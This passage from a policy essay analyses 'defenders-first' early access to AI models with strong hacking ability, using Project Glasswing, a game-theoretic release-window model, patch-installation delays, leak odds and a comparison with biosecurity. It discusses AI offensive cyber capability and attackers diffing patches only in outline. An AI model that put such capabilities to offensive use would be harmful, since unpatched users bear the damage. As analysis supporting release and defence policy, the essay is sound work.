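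In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data in the May update "fishy" and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check later that it didn't invent or alter any of them. No such check exists for the partners' own findings, and Anthropic hasn't given a total for how many of those the partners fixed.

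That missing number matters because companies seem to fix their own code much faster than open-source volunteers do. In the three weeks before the May update, business customers used an ordinary public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

### How long the head start lasted

The defenders' head start lasted a few weeks when measured against other closed models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. But OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and cut off their access, so attackers didn't gain unrestricted use of the same abilities.

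The defenders' head start ends when attackers can get an open-weight model of similar capability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about 20 weeks after the Glasswing launch and only about 12 weeks after hospitals and water companies joined in June. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models of similar capability "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai took less than three. GLM-5.3 was still weaker at building complete attacks, so the head start against those was probably longer.

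### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic model from July 2026, gives a way to estimate whether that head start was long enough. Its three players are a developer, a defender and an attacker, and each round lasts a week.

1. The developer commits to a release window, which is the number of weeks that the defender has the new model before the attacker does. A window of zero is general release. The developer can also choose an embargo, under which both sides keep the previous model for all 48 weeks.
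2. The defender and attacker race over each software flaw. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player has.
3. Once the patch ships, users install it gradually, and everyone has it after nine weeks. An attacker with a working exploit does damage every week, in proportion to the share of users who are still unprotected.
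4. The developer's payoff is minus the damage and the defender's costs, minus a charge for each week of delay. It picks the window with the highest payoff, knowing that both sides will respond as well as they can.

A step that succeeds with probability 0.31 a week takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. The next table adds up the average times of the steps for a single flaw to show why the window matters. It uses Landolt and colleagues' success rates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and leaves out the attacker's option of copying the patch.

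| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 |

The attacker has fewer steps, so a better model for both sides doesn't give the defender an advantage. When Landolt and colleagues give both players the same model and improve it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's expected loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the attacker stays one generation behind, the loss falls to 9.5 and the frequency to 0.26. This is why they say that the gap between the two sides matters, rather than the level they share.

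The level still matters, though. With GPT-4o's success rates, the same calculation shows that the defender would have a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would have an exploit after about 39. On these figures, better models have removed a lead that defenders once had.

To allow for errors in the success rates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four successive releases and solved the game again for each set.

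| New model (previous model) | Draws in which defenders-first was best | Median window | Fall in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These runs model only one flaw. With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, and the defender's loss is about a quarter lower than under general release.

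A quarter is far less than the 70% in the release example. If a head start cut the loss in the harmful state only from 100 to 74, maximin would still choose defenders-first release, but by 6 points over withholding instead of 50. Maxmin expected utility, with the range of probabilities given earlier, would also still choose it by a much smaller margin, with scores of about −14 for defenders-first release, −16 for withholding and −18 for general release.

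### How far to trust the game

The success rates are the weakest part of the analysis. Nobody can observe them, so Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate each rate from benchmark results while playing five different experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The random draws reflect how much the five estimates differed. That is a poor guide to how wrong they might all be, because one model playing five roles is likely to make the same mistake in all of them. The 80% to 95% is therefore the share of draws around one model's estimates, and the real uncertainty is probably wider.

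The researchers also had to choose the penalty for delay, since no public data could settle it. They tried a range of values and chose 0.05 a week from the band in which some intermediate window is best. At that rate, a 24-week window carries a penalty of 1.2 and brings a gain of 3.5. They report that early access stays optimal for Mythos Preview across the penalties they examined, but its best length shrinks as the penalty rises. They don't treat the number of weeks as a precise recommendation, which is sensible, because it doubled when they added a second flaw and Glasswing uncovered thousands.

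Other assumptions in the game bias its estimate of harm in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can, and this makes the estimate too low. The assumption that the attacker wants only to do damage and ignores its own costs pushes the estimate up.

The embargo is the assumption that matters most for a cautious rule. It holds both sides at the previous generation for the whole 48 weeks, as if no other developer existed. In the overtaken state of the release example, a rival's model ends the embargo early, while defenders are still unprepared. The game leaves out this possibility, so it makes withholding and long windows look better than they are. A 24-week window for Mythos Preview would have run about four weeks past the publication of GLM-5.3. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

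### Who counts as a defender?

A developer that gives some people access first has to choose them, and may have commercial reasons to favour one group over another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* calls Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and notes that it left out OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The launch partners were mostly large American companies. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai was advertising its own product, but Anthropic, which had admitted about 200 organisations, itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

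Even a small number of partners can protect many people, because a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries with no partner. Access for 200 well-chosen maintainers can therefore do more good than access for 200 hospitals. But those maintainers can't check a hospital's own badly configured network or the scheduling program that someone wrote for it in 2009. Hospitals need access themselves for that, or a tool that does the work for them. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* explains that independent researchers and open-source maintainers have been able to apply for the lowest tier since October. This came after GLM-5.3, so they had no head start.

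Wider access also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each organisation has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of letting an attacker in during the window, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. Anthropic runs the model on its own systems and can close a stolen account, so this kind of leak is much less serious than a theft of the weights. A stolen list of unpatched flaws could be worse than either in the short run.

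Tools that return only a patch or an alert ease this conflict, because an attacker who gains access to one can't get the model to write exploits. They seem the best way to reach small organisations quickly. They don't suit a specialist who needs to confirm that a flaw is dangerous, because that often requires building the attack.

### Patches that nobody has installed

A head start protects users only once the fix is installed on their machines. By the game's averages, a defender who started when Glasswing launched would have shipped a patch after 10 weeks and had it on every machine after 19, just before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A defender who started in June would have shipped a patch by then, but it would have reached only about a quarter of users.

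The patch may have made things worse for the other three quarters, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time from a patch to a working exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. In their model with two flaws and slow installation, attackers use this method up to 54% of the time.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. A longer head start would help them, but a model that is better at finding flaws would mostly add to their backlog of reports. Landolt and colleagues, using a different approach, similarly find that the speed at which the AI writes and tests patches affects the defender's losses more than anything else it does. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, provided as credits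 for using Claude. The credits can help produce more draft patches, but people still have to review them.

### Why biology is different

Software defenders can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, because the flaw is already in the program. An engineered virus doesn't exist until somebody makes it, so defenders don't know which vaccine to develop. Even when they know, developing it takes a long time. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer. A 20-week head start would have covered less than half of those eleven months.

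A patch also removes a particular flaw permanently, whereas an attacker who learns of a vaccine can choose a different virus. So in biology a head start may well prevent less than a fifth of the harm, and below that threshold withholding is again the maximin choice. The threat of a rival's release is also a much weaker argument against withholding than it was in cybersecurity, because defenders lose little by missing early access if they could not have done much with it.

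Some biological defences can be updated quickly, as software can. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests, and with early access to a model they could find orders that their screening misses and update it within weeks. Stockpiles of masks, better ventilation and networks for spotting outbreaks would work against almost any virus, but they take years to build, and a few months with a better model won't speed that up much.

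Trusted access in biology therefore makes more sense as a lasting restriction than as a head start. Anthropic's 2025 exemptions for vetted users of Opus 4 already worked this way, with no date set for lifting the restriction on everyone else. The vetting has to be stricter than for cybersecurity, because even if a developer closes a stolen account, it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has read them.
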